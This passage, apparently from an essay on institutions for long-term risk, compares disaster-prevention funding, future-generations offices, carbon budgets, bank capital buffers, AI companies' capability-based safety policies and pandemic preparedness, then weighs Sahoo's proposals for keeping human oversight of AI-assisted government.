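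BRIC was also slow before anyone tried to end it. Communities asked for $15.7 billion in its first four rounds, more than three times what was on offer. FEMA selected projects worth $4.6 billion, but by March 2026 it had committed only $1 billion of that. Even for the 2020 round, it had committed only about half. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026), a blog post about a report by Congress's auditors, says that FEMA had closed out just 37 projects by March 2025. With so few projects finished, few residents would notice if the programme disappeared. Reserving money for prevention may therefore do little good without enough staff to spend it, and the same auditors warned in GAO's *FEMA Workforce* that staff cuts could affect the agency's readiness.

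### Offices that speak for the future

People who are not yet born can't vote or lobby, so several countries have appointed somebody to speak for them.

| Office | Years as a separate office | Main power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Since 1993 | Members of parliament study long-term questions and respond to a government report on the future |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Since 2016 | Reviews public bodies and makes recommendations they must answer |
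| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001 to 2006 | Could demand information and time to comment on bills, which let it delay them |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | 2008 to 2011 | Could investigate complaints and take part in court cases |

The two offices that could obstruct other people's decisions lasted about five years or less. Israel's parliament did not replace its commissioner when the first term ended, and later abolished the post. Hungary made its ombudsman a deputy in a general human rights office. Finland's committee has lasted more than thirty years, perhaps because its members belong to the parliament they advise.

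Four cases can't establish that power shortens an office's life. Hungary's government was rewriting the whole constitution at the time, so the office might have lost its independence even if it had made no enemies. But the pattern would be unsurprising, because an office that delays a bill makes enemies immediately, while the people it protects cannot yet defend it.

An institution's survival is also weak evidence of its influence. The Welsh commissioner opposed a motorway around Newport, and in 2019 the first minister cancelled it, citing its cost and its effect on the environment. The commissioner's objections may have contributed to the decision, but the cost alone might have led the first minister to cancel the road.

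### Targets that outlast a government

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to keep emissions within five-year limits called carbon budgets. Parliament sets each budget about twelve years before it begins, when few of the ministers who will have to meet it are in office. An independent committee recommends the level and reports on progress every year, and the government has to reply. A slow problem therefore gets a regular public review, even in years without floods or heatwaves.

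Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022, although recession and the pandemic made this easier. Campaigners could go to court when plans for later budgets looked inadequate. The High Court ruled against the government in 2022 and 2024, and each time ministers had to produce a new plan. The judges could not cut emissions themselves, so the Act is more reliable at making a government explain how it will meet a target than at making it meet the target.

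A later parliament can repeal the Act by an ordinary majority. The Conservatives tightened its 2050 target to net zero in 2019, but in October 2025 they promised to repeal the Act if they returned to power. The Act makes a change of course public and slow, which may be the most that one parliament can fairly impose on a later one.

### Rules with a preset trigger

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required banks to hold a buffer of extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Under the international standard, a bank needs core capital worth at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of another 2.5%. If its core capital falls below the combined 7%, the bank must keep part of its profits instead of paying them out, and nobody has to persuade a minister that it is in trouble first. At 6%, for example, it has to keep 60% of its profits, and the share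 rises as its capital falls.

Regulators use their judgment to set a second buffer, which they are supposed to raise when lending is booming and release in a downturn. The Bank of England had raised its buffer to 1% and cut it to zero in March 2020, as intended. The US Federal Reserve kept its buffer at zero throughout the expansion before the pandemic, so it had nothing to release. The Fed may have had good reasons, but a buffer that regulators must choose to raise in good times is exposed to the same bias it was meant to correct.

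Some AI developers have adopted triggers of their own. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to set levels of capability, and promised not to train more powerful models unless adequate safeguards were ready. The policy had some effect in May 2025, when the company released a model with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

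In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back training, arguing that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while competitors continued. The revised policy relies more on publishing risk reports and safety plans. OpenAI had already reserved the right in 2025 to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Both policies are understandable responses to competition, but they show the weakness of a trigger that the company itself can change, whereas a bank can't lower its own capital requirement when another bank takes more risks.

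### What COVID-19 left behind

A pandemic that killed millions of people should have produced lasting prevention, if any crisis could. American preparedness had slowly declined before it. The federal government's main preparedness grants to state and local health departments fell from about $940 million a year in the early 2000s to $675 million in 2020, and local health departments lost about a sixth of their staff between 2008 and 2019.

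During the pandemic, Congress provided far more, including over $7 billion for public health workers in a single 2021 law. By 2022 local departments had regained most of the staff they had lost. But much of this money was temporary. The regular preparedness grants rose only to $735 million in 2023, less than half their early level after inflation. In March 2025 the federal government moved to cancel about $11 billion in remaining pandemic-era health grants.

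The White House set up a unit for global health security after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, dissolved it in 2018 and restored it in 2021. Congress created a pandemic office by law in 2022, but by mid-2025 it had hardly any staff. As with BRIC, a law could keep an institution in existence without making the executive use it.

Countries have also tried to prepare together. In May 2025 World Health Organization (WHO) members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. But countries can't join until negotiators finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens. It would have countries quickly share samples and genetic data, and receive fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that result. Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026. In June WHO's leadership appealed to heads of government in an *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations*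 (2026). The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Fading attention explains only part of the delay. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates were still discussing in September which pathogens the annex should cover, and that some saw no reason to rush when the stakes were so high. Poorer countries have good reason to insist on guaranteed vaccines before they promise to share samples, because richer countries bought most of the early doses during COVID-19. But if a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any given year, the chance of one starting during seven years without an agreement is about 13%.

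### Two cases of early action

Governments have sometimes acted before most of the harm arrived. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

Satellite maps of the ozone hole gave the public something to see, although scientists had not yet proved what caused it. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few producers to persuade or police, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell substitutes. The treaty also began modestly, so governments could act before settling every question. It required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and members could later tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. They moved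 to a complete phase-out once the evidence was stronger.

The Year 2000 problem had almost none of these advantages. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. The fault affected a huge number of systems, and repairs cost hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide. But everyone knew the deadline, programmers knew how to fix the fault, and a company that ignored it risked losing its payroll or billing system. Each organisation kept most of the benefit of its own repairs, unlike a country that cuts its CFCs.

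Few serious failures followed, and some people concluded that the repairs had been a waste. Countries that had spent much less also had few problems, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. But those countries often used fewer computers, or benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired.

A deadline, a vivid image and a small number of producers all seem to help, but neither case had all three. Both had a solution that people understood and could afford, and that powerful companies had a reason to accept. Like CFCs, the most advanced AI has few producers, but there is no agreed solution, and no one knows when one would have to be ready.

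### Sahoo's proposals

Sahoo thinks lighter safeguards would fail because they depend on the expertise they are supposed to protect. For example, a register of objections to AI decisions is little use once nobody can tell which objections are sound. Sahoo therefore proposes four larger changes and accepts that all of them would make government less efficient.

The first is a constitutionally protected prevention budget that a legislature could change only by a supermajority and that could not be spent on emergencies. BRIC's history supports part of this idea, since weaker legal protections kept billions of dollars out of the relief fund. It also shows the idea's limit, because a constitution can more easily reserve money than make an unwilling agency spend it well.

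Requiring a two-thirds vote to change the budget also raises a democratic objection, because just over a third of legislators could preserve spending that most voters opposed. Defenders can reply that constitutions already restrain majorities to protect people who would otherwise lose out, and that future citizens have no vote. That reply is stronger for a small budget than for a large one. A milder rule would let an ordinary majority take the money if it first published an estimate of the resulting harm and then held a separate recorded vote.

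A protected budget might also stop officials from moving money as risks change, for example from flood defences to wildfire prevention when wildfires become the greater danger. Sahoo regards some waste as necessary for staying prepared, but much of it seems avoidable. The law could protect the total for prevention and let officials choose the projects. It should also adjust the total for inflation, because at 3% a year a fixed sum loses about a quarter of its value in ten years.

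Capture is harder to prevent. Contractors who build levees would lobby for levees, and an agency with a guaranteed budget would have less reason to spend it carefully. Since successful prevention leaves little to see, outsiders would struggle to tell a good agency from a wasteful one. Independent audits and published estimates of the harm averted would help, as long as the auditors did not depend on the agency for work.

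Sahoo's second proposal is to reserve some important decisions for human deliberation, even if AI would make them better, so that officials stay in practice. Airlines have a similar reason to make pilots fly by hand from time to time. But tired officials might quietly ask an AI system and sign its answer. Reserving all important decisions would also lead to more mistakes if AI were more accurate than officials. Officials could instead decide a random 5% of cases without help before seeing the AI system's recommendation. That would preserve some skill, and comparing the answers would show how far people and the system differed.

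Regions, generations and sectors would also hold separate forums to debate what society should value, with AI helping to organise information but not replacing the discussion. This addresses the danger that governments will be locked into old goals. Organised groups could dominate the forums, though choosing members by lot would reduce that risk. Governments could also ignore the forums, but a duty to respond, like the one in Wales, would at least make doing so embarrassing. Even with these safeguards, the forums would not prevent lock-in unless they had some power over an AI system's goals.

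The last and least convincing proposal is to put barriers between the economy, politics and culture, including limits on the movement of capital and on companies' political speech. Capital controls would affect far more than AI, and a 2010 US Supreme Court ruling protects companies' independent spending on American elections. Officials with the power to decide which cultural institutions count as independent might use it against their critics. Narrower rules, such as requiring AI companies to disclose their lobbying, would achieve less but do less damage.

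All four proposals raise the question of why a short-sighted government would adopt them. One answer is that governments are less short-sighted at some times than at others. Congress created BRIC's funding rule after the destructive hurricanes of 2017, and regulators designed the bank buffers after a crash. In Sahoo's simulation, protected budgets alone delay the point of no return to 38 years, but the model leaves out rebuilding, so that figure is a poor guide to how well the reforms would work.

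### What carries over to AI

The more durable devices work without a fresh decision each year, and someone outside the government of the day can object when they stop working. BRIC only partly met these conditions. British campaigners can challenge a carbon budget in court, and regulators can stop a bank's dividends, but a company's own safety policy gives outsiders no comparable right. Finland's committee is an exception to this pattern, but it has survived partly by demanding little, so judging institutions by whether they survive will tend to favour weak ones.

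Long-term targets suit a problem like climate change because the desired result changes slowly. AI changes too quickly for them. If a dangerous ability doubled every six months, it would grow eightfold in the 18 months that a budget might take to prepare, and about a thousandfold over a five-year carbon budget. If a government fixed detailed safeguards at the start, they would probably not fit the systems in use by the end.

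Triggers based on capability adapt better because they can take effect whenever a model reaches a given level. They need a test that companies can't easily game, a regulator that can act on the result, and experts already employed when the result arrives. Reserved money therefore seems better spent on those experts than on buying particular safeguards years in advance.

A loss of human expertise has no obvious trigger for government action, but an outside auditor could create one by planting errors in an AI system's recommendations and counting how many an agency's staff catch. If they caught 80 out of 100 in the first year, the law could require the agency to return some decisions to people and hire more staff once the count fell below 60. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop, provided the errors were equally hard to spot each year.
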